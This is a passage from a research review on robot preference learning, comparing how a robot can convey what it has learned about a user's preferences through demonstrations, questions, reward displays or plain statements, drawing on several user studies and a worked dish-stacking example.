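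### What the experiments didn't compare

The in-person studies compare the combined robot with one that ignores its audience completely, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from modelling the user. The informative robot chose among randomly generated pairs, many of which would have varied features it had already learned about. A robot could avoid many of these pairs just by generating better trajectories. *CRED*, by Tung and colleagues, compares the best trajectories under different weights from the robot's belief. For the dish robot, this produces the revealing question, a choice between low and high paths that both stack the plates, without any model of the user.

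Simply playing back the learned behaviour is another untested alternative. The combined robot's later questions come close to demonstrating what it has learned, so people may have deployed it because they had seen it do the task properly several times. They might have been just as confident in an informative robot that showed its current best trajectory after every few answers.

No condition directly displayed the robot's belief, either. The informative robot could have asked the same questions and added, "I know you want the plates stacked, but I don't know how high to carry them." The studies therefore support choosing revealing questions over purely informative ones, but they can't show that questions convey a belief better than a direct report. A small study in the 2023 review by Habibian and colleagues did display what a robot had learned. Its 12 participants corrected the robot's movements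 instead of answering questions, and the robot learned more accurately with the display than when participants had to judge what it had learned from its movements alone.

Some participants in the question studies also said they didn't know which part of a question to focus on. One option might have the right height but the wrong stacking, and the other the reverse. Habibian and colleagues had expected people to choose by whichever feature mattered more to them, but some were confused. The researchers now suspect that a robot can vary several features in a question meant to reveal what it has learned, but should vary only one in a question meant to get an answer it can learn from. Merker and colleagues found that robots learned people's preferences better when each question came with an explanation of which features to compare.

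### Does the argument rule out a direct report?

Habibian and colleagues summarise the robot's belief because nobody could take in all of it. The preference weights are continuous, so the belief covers infinitely many possibilities.

This is a good argument for a short summary, but it applies equally to summaries of behaviour and of weights. The paper's first example of a compact description is the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution fitted to the belief over weights. With two features, that description has four numbers, as many as the behaviour summary. Habibian and colleagues say their method isn't tied to either choice.

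When the robot communicates through questions, a summary of behaviour has one advantage over a summary of weights. A question consists of trajectories, and trajectories have features, so the user model can compare the question with the behaviour summary directly. To compare it with a summary of weights, the model would also have to compute what a robot with those weights would show. This advantage disappears when the robot can use a screen or a sentence. The paper describes language and augmented reality as complementary to questions and recommends studying them together.

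### Separating the question from the statement

A single question may not be the best way for an agent both to learn and to tell the human what it knows. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026) separate the two in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*. They name the work of Habibian and colleagues as the closest to their own. In Mirenzi and Admoni's system, the human chooses what to teach by building a pair of examples and marking the better one. Before the human teaches, the robot can make an *understanding statement*, which is also a pair with the better example marked. This tells the teacher something the robot has already learned, without asking for an answer.

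A robot doesn't know the answer to its own question, so it can expect to learn at most one bit from a two-way choice. Letting the human choose the pair can teach it more, because a teacher who knows the answer can pick a pair that rules out more than half of the remaining possibilities. The teacher must know what the robot currently believes to do this, and that knowledge becomes outdated if somebody else teaches the robot in the meantime.

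Suppose one parent teaches the dish robot to stack the plates, and the other later teaches it to carry them low. When the first parent returns, they would learn nothing new from a statement about stacking. The robot should show them a low path marked as better than a high one, because they don't know it has learned this. Mirenzi and Admoni's robot makes this choice by estimating what the teacher thinks the robot knows. From the statements that fit its own belief, it picks the one that would correct the teacher's picture the most. Mirenzi and Admoni compare this with a *mean statement*, which summarises the robot's average belief regardless of who is listening.

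In simulations with up to 30 features, a robot that chose its own questions needed about 1.6 rounds per feature to learn the reward well. A robot whose teachers always knew its belief needed about 0.8. When four teachers took turns, the robot needed about 1.1 rounds per feature without any statements and 0.95 with the targeted statements. Statements of the mean helped with 10 features but not with 20 or more.

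The effects on people were smaller. In an online study, 101 participants taught a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate, taking turns with a simulated teacher whose lessons they couldn't see. The robot's final belief was closer to the right answer with targeted statements than with mean statements or none, by about a quarter to a third of a standard deviation. To isolate the participants' contribution, Mirenzi and Admoni measured how much regret the participants' lessons removed. On this measure, targeted statements did better than no statements, but not significantly better than mean statements.

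Targeted statements depend on the robot's estimate of its teacher, and revealing questions depend on the formula for how users interpret them. Both methods assume one fixed way of interpreting what the robot shows. *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) loosens this assumption with a learner that keeps several models of its teacher and works out which one fits. In one simulated example, the learner ended up giving the correct model a probability of 0.9.

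Nobody has yet shown whether a separate statement works better than a well-chosen question. Mirenzi and Admoni's participants also completed two blocks in which the robot chose the questions, but the paper's analysis excludes those blocks.

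## Does the human need the preferences themselves or only the behaviour they produce?

Different preference weights often produce the same behaviour, so reporting the weights directly can draw the user's attention to differences that have no effect. But two robots that behave identically in one kitchen may behave differently in the next, so a demonstration can hide a difference that will matter later.

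### Different rewards, same behaviour

Rescaling all the weights has no effect on behaviour, which is why the dish robot's θ has a fixed length. A less obvious change is possible when the robot earns its reward step by step. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that a designer can choose any *potential* Φ, a number attached to each state of the world, and add its change to the reward for each step:

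new reward = old reward + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. Suppose γ = 1 and the robot earns 1 for putting the plates on the stack and 0 for everything else. It starts three squares from the stack. Let Φ be minus the distance to the stack while the robot holds the plates, and 0 once it has put them down.

| Path | Added reward at each step | Total added |
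|---|---|---|
| Straight to the stack | +1, +1, +1, 0 | 3 |
| One square back, then to the stack | −1, +1, +1, +1, +1, 0 | 3 |
| Plates put down one square short | +1, +1, +1 | 3 |

Every path gains 3, so the best path stays the same. But someone reading the new reward would see a point for each square of progress and might expect the robot to hurry. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling, this *potential-based shaping* is the only change that preserves the best behaviour in every environment.

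*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies how much of a reward function can be learned from data. A reward function is *partially identifiable* if several versions of it fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data. This is harmless if all the versions give the same result in the intended use. When people compare whole trajectories and make mistakes according to the Boltzmann model, their answers cannot distinguish reward functions that differ only by a form of potential-based shaping or in the rewards for steps the robot can never reach. These differences don't affect the robot's best behaviour in that environment.

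A user who never makes mistakes reveals less about their preferences than one who sometimes does. Suppose a user always ranks the dish robot's paths in the order (0,0), (1,0), (0,1), (1,1). This ranking fits both weights A, (−0.6, −0.8), and the weights (−0.28, −0.96). The robot then has to choose between carrying the plates high and stacking them for certain, or taking a low path that leaves them off the stack half the time. The low path is better under A (−0.4 against −0.6) and worse under the other weights (−0.48 against −0.28), so the robot can't work out the right choice from the ranking. If the user made mistakes, with β = 5, they would choose (0,0) over (1,0) about 95% of the time under A and 80% under the other weights, so the robot could tell the weights apart by asking many times. Skalse and colleagues caution that this inference depends heavily on the exact form of the mistakes.

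### Showing the simplest equivalent reward

If many rewards lead to the same behaviour, the agent can display the one that is easiest to read. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) search the shaped versions of a learned reward for the one that minimises a proxy for how hard the reward is to read. One proxy is the average size of the reward per step, which favours rewards that are zero almost everywhere. Another is the average change in reward between steps, which favours smooth rewards.

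On the straight path to the stack, the shaped reward is 1, 1, 1, 1 and the original is 0, 0, 0, 1. The original is better under the first cost function and the shaped version under the second. Jenner and Gleave suggest showing the user the best reward under each cost function. Their method only needs to evaluate the learned reward, so it also works when that reward is a neural network.

They first tested it on a ten-by-ten grid with a reward of 1 at a goal square. After they disguised this reward with three different potentials, one of them random, the method recovered something close to the original each time. It did less well on learned rewards. In the grid, rewards learned from simulated preference comparisons still looked noisy, and rewards learned from demonstrations were even further from the true reward. In a task where a car must climb a hill, the learned rewards became much simpler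 but kept some noise.

Jenner and Gleave think this remaining noise probably reflects real errors in the learned reward, since shaping could not remove it. Their evidence consists of plots, and they did not test whether seeing the simplified rewards helped people predict behaviour.

An agent that is still learning should simplify each reward it samples from its belief before it reports how much the samples vary. Otherwise, two rewards that differ only by shaping would look like disagreement. The agent could also group its samples by *EPIC distance*, a measure from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) that is designed to treat such equivalent rewards as the same. The paper found that a learned reward at a small distance from the true one led to low regret. It suggests that people could study one reward from a cluster and get some guarantees about the others, so an agent might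 report one reward from each cluster with the cluster's probability.

### The same behaviour in one kitchen, different behaviour in the next

Suppose the dish robot has learned that its user wants the plates low and stacked, but can't tell whether the user's weights are A or a new candidate, D = (−0.8, −0.6). A person with weights D cares more about height than about stacking. The robot works in two kitchens. One has a clear counter, and in the other, the vase from the earlier example leaves only (1,0) and (0,1) available.

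| Kitchen | Choice under A | Choice under D |
|---|---|---|
| Clear counter | Low and stacked | Low and stacked |
| Vase in the way | High and stacked (−0.6 against −0.8) | Low and off the stack (−0.6 against −0.8) |

If A and D are equally likely, the behaviour summary for the clear kitchen has a mean of 0 and a spread of 0 for both features, which suggests that the robot has nothing left to learn. In the kitchen with the vase, both means and both spreads are 0.5.

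A direct report can miss the gap too. "I'm sure you want the plates low and stacked" is true under both A and D. If the robot reports the size and direction of each weight, it will say that both weights have an average size of 0.70 and that there is a 100% chance the user wants less of each feature. The user will learn about the gap only if the robot adds, "I don't know which of the two matters more to you."

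Knowing the weights accurately is useful in every kitchen because it limits the regret. If the true weights are θ and the robot acts on θ′, then

regret ≤ ‖θ − θ′‖ × ‖f(best trajectory) − f(chosen trajectory)‖

Under θ′, the robot's chosen path scores at least as well as the best path, so any regret must come from the difference between θ and θ′. For A and D in the kitchen with the vase, the limit on regret is 0.4 and the actual regret is 0.2. Zero regret in the clear kitchen does not limit regret elsewhere.

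The problem is worse when actions have random outcomes. Suppose a plate slid across the counter lands on the stack half the time and beside it half the time. One robot values these outcomes at +1 and −1, and another at −1 and +1. Sliding is worth 0 on average to both, so they behave identically. On a slippery counter where plates nearly always miss, the first would avoid sliding and the second would choose it. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if a reward can depend on the outcome of an action, demonstrations leave the reward essentially unconstrained wherever the outcome probabilities change.

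A user watching the robot work is in much the same position as an algorithm learning from demonstrations, so this limit should apply to the user too. Comparing trajectories avoids the limit because the person says which outcome they prefer. A robot trained on comparisons may therefore have learned preferences that its ordinary behaviour can't reveal.

Behaviour can also hide faults in a learned reward that appear when a designer retrains the robot. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) found that some learned rewards could not train a new agent from scratch. Researchers may miss this if they check only the agent that trained alongside the reward.

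One remedy is to show behaviour in several environments. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) presents an algorithm that chooses where an expert should demonstrate. Given 100 random mazes, it learned as much from 20 demonstrations as an algorithm that worked through the mazes in turn learned from 100. It often picked mazes where walls blocked every goal. The simulated expert wandered at random in these mazes, which revealed that no reachable square was better than another.

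When all the environments gave the same information about the reward, choosing among them made no difference, and plain imitation worked about as well. Villin and colleagues also prove that if none of the available environments reveals some part of the reward, more demonstrations won't either. The dish robot's user would need to see what the robot does when there is a vase on the counter, perhaps in a simulation, even if their own counter is clear. A person would probably learn less from each demonstration than the algorithm did.

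### Instructions and descriptions

People face a similar choice when they advise others. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) compare two ways of telling an agent which mushrooms to pick. An *instruction* names an action, such as picking the spotted red mushroom. A *description* gives the value of a feature, such as −2 for blue. The instruction doesn't help in a patch without that mushroom, while the description applies wherever there are blue mushrooms.

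The paper scores a piece of advice by how much it helps over H choices, one in the present situation and the rest in unknown future ones:

value = (1/H) × present reward + (1 − 1/H) × average future reward

In simulations, instructions produced more reward when the horizon H was 1, and descriptions produced more as H grew. When H was large enough, the simulated speaker described the value of green even when it was irrelevant to the current choice. Sumers and colleagues then asked people to advise tourists, and analysed 2,772 pieces of advice from 99 participants. Participants favoured instructions when a tourist would visit one patch and descriptions when the tourist would visit more.

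In this study humans advise agents, whereas the dish robot has to inform a human. Part of the argument still holds, because the number of situations a message covers depends on its content, whoever sends it. A demonstration covers one situation, as an instruction does, while a report of the weights covers many, as a description does. For the dish robot, H would be the number of different situations it will meet before its user checks on it again.

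Other parts apply less well to the dish robot. The simulated listener calculated each single-step choice from the description, but a person who hears the robot's weights has to work out a whole path. The speaker also knew the true rewards, while the robot is unsure of them.

The model's ideal speaker chooses its statements only for their effect on what the listener does, so it may exaggerate and give a feature's value as +2 when it is +1. The participants often preferred the true value. A robot should also give the true value, because its user needs to know what it has learned. Unlike the agent in the study, the user knows their own preferences, so they can check a statement like "stacking matters more to you than height" without imagining a particular kitchen.

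### Learning the weights, or only what they change

The robot has to make the same choice when it decides what to ask. Information gain favours questions that reduce uncertainty about the weights, whether or not this would change the robot's behaviour. To tell A from D, the dish robot could ask its user to choose between (1,0), high and stacked, and (0,1), low and off the stack. With β = 5 and A and D equally likely, the information gain is 0.16 bits in either kitchen. In the clear kitchen, the answer can't change what the robot does, so it doesn't reduce regret. In the kitchen with the vase, it cuts the expected regret from 0.10 to 0.05.

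*Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2020) presents a method that chooses questions by their effect on behaviour. The method samples possible weights and finds the best path for each. For each pair of weights, it calculates each path's regret, which is how badly that path would do if the other weights were the true ones. It adds the two regrets, multiplies the sum by the probabilities of both sets of weights, and shows the user the pair of paths with the highest result. In the clear kitchen, the regret between A and D is zero, so the robot would have no reason to ask about the difference.

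With simulated users in a four-feature driving task, information gain learned the weights more accurately, but the two methods produced equally good driving after ten questions. When the researchers added more features, the regret method had nearly found the best path in three-quarters of the runs after eight questions, while information gain made little progress after the sixth. The regret method's questions were also easier, with an average 94% chance of a correct answer in the four-feature task, compared with 84% for information gain.

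Wilde and colleagues also tested whether the error in the car's learned weights or the error in its path better predicts how well it will drive in new traffic. Path error is how much worse the car's path is than the best path, judged by the user's true preferences. In the four-feature task, path error in the original scenario had a correlation of 0.92 with path error in new ones, while weight error had a correlation of only 0.28. With more features, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.27.

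The new driving scenarios differed only in where the other car started, so the car probably faced much the same trade-offs, which may be why this result seems to contradict the example of the two kitchens. Weights that were almost exactly right led to the best path in every scenario. When the weight errors were larger, their size was a poor guide to how good the path would be, and robots usually still have such errors after a few questions. In a third task, a robot crossed a building where the user had marked areas as desirable or undesirable. Neither error predicted how well it would do with a new start and goal, because most features concerned just one area. For example, a good route past the loading bay didn't show how well the robot would handle a corridor it had never entered.

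A measure of behaviour applies only to the scenarios in which it is computed, as *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) points out. In *Do we use the Right Measure?*, Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) reviewed the measures researchers use to evaluate learned rewards and found that both main classes can fail to indicate how good the robot's behaviour is.

In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) let the designer choose a function f(R, R′) that scores how alike two rewards are for the purpose at hand, for example by whether they rank a set of trajectories in the same way. The robot then asks the question that should leave the rewards in its belief most alike on average. Information gain is a special case in which f measures certainty about the weights themselves.

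The trajectories in f can come from the place where the robot will work. In one simulation, a feeding robot asked about the movements of one make of arm and used the answers to control another. In a second simulation, a system asked about comments on a veterinary forum in order to judge writing on a philosophy forum. The method did better than information gain at learning rewards for the new setting, although all the users were simulated. If f checked only whether two rewards lead to the same path, the dish robot would ignore the difference between A and D when its designer supplied only the clear kitchen, but would ask about it when the designer supplied both kitchens.

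Recent work continues to use the weights. Merker and colleagues still use information gain, but their robot starts with no assumptions about the weights of features that earlier teaching left unclear, and assumes near-zero weights for any feature that a language model classifies as irrelevant to the task. In simulation, this improved on the standard starting belief by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. But a feature that is irrelevant to one task may matter in another, so the robot would have to reassess which features are relevant if its task changed.

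### Fixed tasks and changing ones

If the dish robot will only work at the same clear counter, its user needs to know only what it will do there. The robot should learn the weights only as far as they affect that behaviour, and show the user the behaviour. Telling the user that the robot can't distinguish A from D would waste their attention.

If the designer can list the ways the task will change, behaviour may still be enough. The robot can show what it would do in each listed situation, and the designer can use the same situations to choose the robot's questions. If nobody can list the changes in advance, the robot should try to learn the weights themselves and report the trade-offs between them.

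Heart transplant allocation is a task of this kind. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare the overall results of an allocation system, such as survival after transplants, deaths on the waiting list and fairness, instead of choosing between individual patients. Because the results a system can achieve change with the patients, the supply of donors and medical practice, the researchers asked about hypothetical results, whether or not a current policy could achieve them. They then learned how much weight people give to each goal.

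This took about 40 questions per person. Measured by the participants' combined weights, the researchers' optimised policy achieved 95% of the best result possible in hindsight, compared with 66% for the current US policy. If the supply of donors changes, Zilberstein and colleagues can use the same weights to evaluate the newly possible policies.

A household robot's user usually needs to see only the behaviour, but sometimes needs to know about the preferences too. On most nights the counter is clear, and the user only needs to see the low, stacked path. Before the robot moves to another kitchen, it should also tell the user that it hasn't learned whether height or stacking matters more to them.

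## Which do people understand better when behaviour and statements are compared?

The dish robot's user could watch it put away a load of plates or read a sentence about what it has learned. In relevant experiments, statements have usually helped people describe an agent's preferences and find gaps in its knowledge. They have less reliably helped people predict the agent's next move. Most of these studies are small, and some gave the statement an advantage that wouldn't be guaranteed with a real robot.

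### Two ways to explain and two kinds of understanding

Sanneman and Shah divide explanations of a reward function into two groups. *Feature-space* explanations describe the features and their weights, as in "stacking matters more to you than height". *Policy-space* explanations convey what an agent with that reward would do, for example by showing a trajectory. (A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions.)

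People's understanding divides in much the same way. Sanneman's thesis proposes four measures of how closely a person's idea of a reward function matches the agent's. She tested them on people and ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying quantities behind many scores. The analysis found two: *feature alignment*, or how similar the person's features and weights are to the agent's, and *policy alignment*, or how similar their policies are. In their heat-map experiments, Sanneman and colleagues measured feature alignment by asking people to rank features, and policy alignment by asking them to draw the best path.

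A person can know a robot's weights without being able to predict its behaviour, and vice versa. Someone who has watched the dish robot at a clear counter can predict how it will handle the next load, while someone who has read its weights may still guess wrongly when a vase is in the way.

The researcher's choice of test can therefore determine whether people appear to understand statements or behaviour better. Someone who has just read the robot's weights can answer a question about them from memory, while someone who has only watched the robot has to infer the answer. Predicting what the robot will do in a familiar situation is easier for the person who has watched it.

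### Direct information and its cost

Sanneman and Shah compared a broad range of explanations in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). They varied the number of features in the reward function, then measured how well people understood it and the mental effort they reported.

People understood the reward less well and reported higher workload when there were more features. Giving them direct information about the reward worked well regardless of the number of features, but they reported higher workload when given full or nearly full information. Abstractions, which merge features, supported understanding better than the other alternatives to direct information. When there were many features, participants also reported lower workload with abstractions and rated them better.

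These results suggest that a robot with two features, like the dish robot, should report both weights. A robot with ten features would do better to merge some of them, and it could use the information-bottleneck method to balance detail against the person's effort. But the experiments tested explanations of a reward function, and a robot that is still learning would also have to report its uncertainty, which adds to the person's workload.

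Factors other than the number of features can also make an explanation hard to use. Experiments in Sanneman's thesis also varied how many tasks people did at once and how many agents were working. People rated scenarios with more agents more positively. She suggests that several agents with simple, separate plans may be easier to interpret than a few agents with complex ones.

When Sanneman and colleagues reviewed earlier studies of AI systems in general, they found that explanations reduced people's workload in some studies by giving them information they needed, increased it in others, and made little difference in others still.

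### Describing an agent and predicting it

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested what people gain from seeing an agent's expected rewards as well as its behaviour. They recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it repeatedly had to choose one of four targets to attack. The agent gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its allies took damage.

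At each of 14 decisions, participants first predicted the agent's choice and then saw what it did. A control group saw only the agent's actions and their results. A second group also saw *reward bars*, which showed how many points of each type the agent expected from each possible action. A third group saw *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of the game that most affect the agent's predictions. The fourth group saw both.

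Reward bars lie somewhere between a list of weights and a demonstration. If the dish robot had learned weights A and a vase blocked the low path to the stack, its bars would show these numbers:

| Option | Points for height | Points for stacking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High and stacked | −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Low and off the stack | 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

The user can see which option the robot will choose and why, without having to multiply weights by features.

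After the last decision, participants described how the agent made its choices, and the researchers scored their descriptions. People who had seen reward bars scored higher than people who hadn't (p = .012). Saliency maps had a weaker effect (p = .086). Only the group that saw both did significantly better than the control group.

Of the 46 participants who wrote that the agent was trying to maximise its score, 36 had seen the bars. This is weak evidence that the bars deepened understanding, because the researchers had introduced them as the agent's predictions of its future score. Stronger evidence comes from eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, who noticed that the agent expected heavy penalties for harming its allies even when it was attacking an enemy. The agent had learned to expect these penalties during training, when it sometimes acted at random and hit its own side.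 Once trained, it seemed never to attack an ally unless it had no other choice, so its behaviour gave little sign of this fault.

None of the explanations was best overall at helping people predict the agent's choices, and people's predictions didn't improve over the 14 decisions. At one decision, 77% of participants guessed wrong. Many expected the agent to attack a weak tank that was threatening an ally, but it attacked a different enemy. Of the 19 people who guessed correctly, about two-thirds had seen reward bars. At another decision, everyone who had seen only the bars guessed wrong.

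More information sometimes made predictions worse. At three decisions, the people who saw both bars and maps were the least accurate and the control group was the most accurate. Comments suggest that some people who saw both tried to account for everything they had seen, while people in the control group used simpler rules, such as "it attacks the weakest enemy". Seeing both explanations also slowed people down by more than the separate delays from bars and maps combined. At four other decisions, at least three-quarters of the control group predicted correctly, so explanations had little room to improve accuracy.

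Anderson and colleagues randomly assigned whole sessions, not individual people, to each type of explanation. If people who attended the same session were alike, the p-values are too small. The results still suggest different uses for the two approaches. A user who wants to check what a robot has learned needs to see its rewards, because its behaviour may not reveal a fault. For routine predictions, watching the robot may be enough, and it can offer an explanation on request.

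### Marking the next move in advance

Watching was not enough in the small study from the 2023 review by Habibian and colleagues, where displays helped a robot learn more accurately. The 12 participants taught a robot arm to assemble a chair by physically correcting its movements. Each person worked with three versions of the robot:

- One conveyed what it had learned only through its movements.
- Another also had a computer screen, which showed the points the arm planned to reach. They were green where the robot was confident and red where it wasn't.
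- The last used an augmented-reality headset to show the same points in the real workspace. A wristband squeezed the person's wrist when the arm approached a point it was unsure about.

The robot trained several neural networks on the same corrections and treated closer agreement between them as higher confidence.

When people saw only the robot's movements, they misread its intention 35% of the time. In one case, the arm was reaching for the leftmost chair leg and the participant "corrected" it towards the rightmost. Nobody made this kind of mistake with either display. Errors in placing the legs were smaller with the headset and wristband than with the screen.

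Participants preferred both displays to movement alone and found them more intuitive, but their trust was significantly higher only with the screen. Some disliked looking away from the robot to check the screen, while others found the headset heavy and uncomfortable.

The displays that Habibian and colleagues call explicit mainly showed behaviour. People could see where the arm would go next, but not which preferences had led it there. The robot had no reward function to display, because it learned directly which action to take in each situation. The displays also added both the plan and the robot's confidence in it, so we can't tell from the experiment which helped more. People probably stopped confusing the chair legs because the plan showed which one the arm was heading for.

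This is a reason for the dish robot to mark its intended path before it moves, with the height in red and the stack in green. A user could then see what it plans to do and which part it is unsure about, without waiting for a mistake.

### Finding the feature to ask about

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) compared behaviour with a statement more directly. The robot either performed a *rollout*, one trajectory under its currently learned reward, or named the feature it was uncertain about, which it first had to identify.

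In their method, a person demonstrates the task several times by guiding the robot arm through it, and the robot measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations. A person who is trying to keep the plates low will carry them at a similar height each time. If the heights vary widely, the person may not care about height, or they may care but have been concentrating on the stack. The robot can't tell which from the demonstrations, so it has to ask.

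What counts as wide variation depends on the feature. Merker and colleagues therefore simulate demonstrators who attend to some features and ignore others, and record how much each feature varies in both cases. The robot can then use Bayes' rule to work out which features the real person probably neglected.

Suppose that the dish robot has seen several demonstrations. The variation in height is nine times as likely if the person ignored height as if they attended to it. The variation in stacking distance is nine times as likely if they attended to stacking as if they ignored it. If all the combinations were equally likely to begin with, and the features vary independently, the result is:

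| What the person neglected | Probability |
|---|---|
| Height only | 0.81 |
| Both height and stacking | 0.09 |
| Neither | 0.09 |
| Stacking only | 0.01 |

The robot would say that it is uncertain about height.

This method would also flag features that nobody cares about, such as the distance from a fork on the table, because people have no reason to keep them constant. Merker and colleagues ask a language model which features a typical person would consider necessary for the task, and drop the rest. In simulations with a robot arm carrying a coffee cup, their method generally recovered the reward faster than asking about randomly chosen features.

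After naming a feature, the robot asks for more demonstrations that focus on it. It treats these new demonstrations as strong evidence about the named feature and weak evidence about everything else, and it does the reverse with the original ones. This weighting matters for interpreting the experiment with people.

### A rollout against a sentence

Merker and colleagues asked 12 people to teach a real robot arm to carry a mug of coffee. They told everyone the four goals, which were to keep the mug upright, close to the table, away from a laptop and away from people. Each participant taught the robot in three ways, in an order that varied between participants:

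- With *no guidance*, the robot simply asked for a demonstration.
- With a *rollout*, it first carried the mug in the way its current reward favoured, and presented this as how it thought it should do the task.
- With an *explanation*, it said that it was uncertain how to handle one feature, such as distance to the laptop, and asked the person to focus on it.

Participants practised with each method and then used it for two tasks, giving three demonstrations per task. The robot needed to learn about distance from people in one task and distance from the laptop in the other. The researchers combined these demonstrations with a fixed set of earlier ones, had the robot learn a reward, and scored the trajectories that this reward favoured against the four goals.

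| | No guidance | Rollout | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in score | −0.018 | −0.016 | +0.021 |
| Workload (out of 100) | 28.1 | 28.3 | 25.6 |
| People who preferred it | 2 | 5 | 5 |

The new demonstrations improved the learned reward only after an explanation. The explanation's advantage over each of the other methods was significant (p < .001), while a rollout was no better than no guidance (p = .966). All the changes were small, though. The explanation's gain was about 2% of the range between the worst and best trajectories available.

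Participants also reported which features they had emphasised. After an explanation, most chose the feature it named, but after a rollout they often chose the wrong one.

This is not surprising, because a single rollout doesn't show the robot's uncertainty. If the dish robot carried one load low and stacked it, a user with weights A would see what they wanted and have no reason to teach height. Only a user with weights B would see something to correct. Even when a rollout looks wrong, it may be wrong in several ways, and the user has to work out which one the robot most needs help with.

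A stronger version of the behavioural approach would show the low path and the high path together, as a revealing question does. Merker and colleagues didn't test this, so their result counts only against behaviour that shows a single best guess.

The explanation also had the advantage of always naming the right feature, because the researchers chose the feature themselves instead of using the robot's estimate. This let them isolate the effect of a correct explanation. A robot that had to diagnose its own uncertainty would sometimes direct people to the wrong feature. Rollouts avoid this problem because they don't depend on a diagnosis.

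### Did the sentence improve the teaching or the learning?

Scores may have been better after an explanation because people gave more useful demonstrations or because the robot made better use of them. In the main comparison, the robot gave special weight to the named feature after an explanation, but treated every feature alike after a rollout or no guidance.

To separate the two causes, Merker and colleagues recalculated the scores with the same weighting for all three methods. The differences were no longer significant (p ≥ .183), although the explanation still tended to do best. Without the weighting, the explanation's score fell from +0.021 to −0.017, about the same as the other methods' main scores. Most of the measured benefit therefore came from how the robot interpreted the demonstrations. With only 12 participants, the study can't rule out a modest improvement in the demonstrations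 themselves.

Merker and colleagues argue that the special weighting is justified only after an explanation. After a rollout, a person might focus on any of the four features, and the robot cannot tell which. Participants' reports of what they emphasised support this argument. Naming a feature is useful because the human and the robot can then both treat the next demonstration as being about that feature. Because this benefit comes from coordination, the scores alone are weak evidence that people understood the robot better. The participants' reports are stronger evidence.

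The sentence did lead people to control the unnamed features less tightly when they moved the arm. For example, when the robot asked about distance from people, participants' average distances from the laptop varied more than three times as much as with no guidance.

The explanation had a less helpful effect on the feature it named, distance from people. In the same task, the average score for that feature barely moved, from 0.412 with no guidance to 0.418 with an explanation, but the standard deviation rose from 0.022 to 0.099. The explanation didn't say what the robot needed to learn about distance, and Merker and colleagues found that people had understood the request in two ways. Some kept the arm as far away as possible, while others demonstrated a safe working distance and brought it closer than they had before.

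The dish robot could cause the same confusion by saying, "I'm uncertain about carrying height." Some users might demonstrate the height they prefer, while others might show the highest they would accept. A longer statement would leave less room for misunderstanding: "I don't know whether you prefer low or high. Please show me the height you like best."

People's preferences were evenly split. Some who preferred the rollout liked having a specific path to fix, and one described making the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory". Some who preferred the explanation liked being able to concentrate on one thing. One person who preferred no guidance said knowing what the robot was confused about made them think harder about how to correct it.

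### Putting the sentence next to the behaviour

A robot can use both behaviour and statements. Merker and colleagues suggest adding a picture of the intended behaviour to the name of the feature. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) combines a summary of an agent's overall behaviour with a breakdown of the rewards behind its individual decisions.

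In *Asking Smarter Questions*, published in October 2026, Merker and colleagues tested combining behaviour with statements on another 12 people. Participants watched two simulated trajectories side by side and picked the one they preferred. In half of the conditions, they were first told in a sentence which feature the robot was uncertain about and asked to focus on it. The researchers also compared the standard starting belief with their informed one, which makes no assumptions about the neglected feature. Everyone tried all four resulting conditions, answering ten questions on each of two tasks.

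The sentence improved the reward that the robot learned (p < .001), and so did the informed starting belief. Either one alone helped about as much as the other, and using both helped most. With the sentence, people also found the questions easier to answer (p = .002) and understood better what each question was for (p = .026). They reported less workload too:

| Starting belief | Workload without sentence | Workload with sentence | Average rank without sentence | Average rank with sentence |
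|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24.7 | 17.6 | 2.75 | 2.17 |
| Informed | 25.1 | 17.2 | 3.00 | 2.08 |

When participants ranked the four conditions by preference, they tended to rank the versions with the sentence higher, but the differences were not significant (p = .231). The sentence also did not significantly change how strongly people felt that the questions covered the important parts of the task (p = .113).

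The sentence reduced workload here but not in the experiment with demonstrations, perhaps because the kind of teaching was different. Answering a question mostly involves comparing, and the sentence cuts the number of features to compare from four to one. A person giving a demonstration still has to guide the arm across the table, whatever the robot says first.

Every participant in the October experiment watched trajectories, so the experiment compared behaviour plus a statement with behaviour alone. It can't show whether a statement would work better by itself. As before, the statement always named the right feature.

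The sentence also came with a change to the learning method. When the robot asked people to focus on one feature, it assumed that they ignored all the others, and it used that assumption both to choose its questions and to interpret the answers. The researchers didn't test the sentence without this change, so the improvement in the learned reward may again come partly from the robot interpreting answers better. The ratings for ease and understanding are more direct evidence that the sentence helped people, although the robot's choice of questions may have affected those too.

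In simulations, the benefit didn't always last. When only one feature was unclear, the learned reward improved quickly with the sentence but got worse after a few questions. The robot can't learn how to balance that feature against the rest from answers that concern only that feature. As it becomes surer that the named feature matters, the other weights have to shrink because the total length of the weights is limited.

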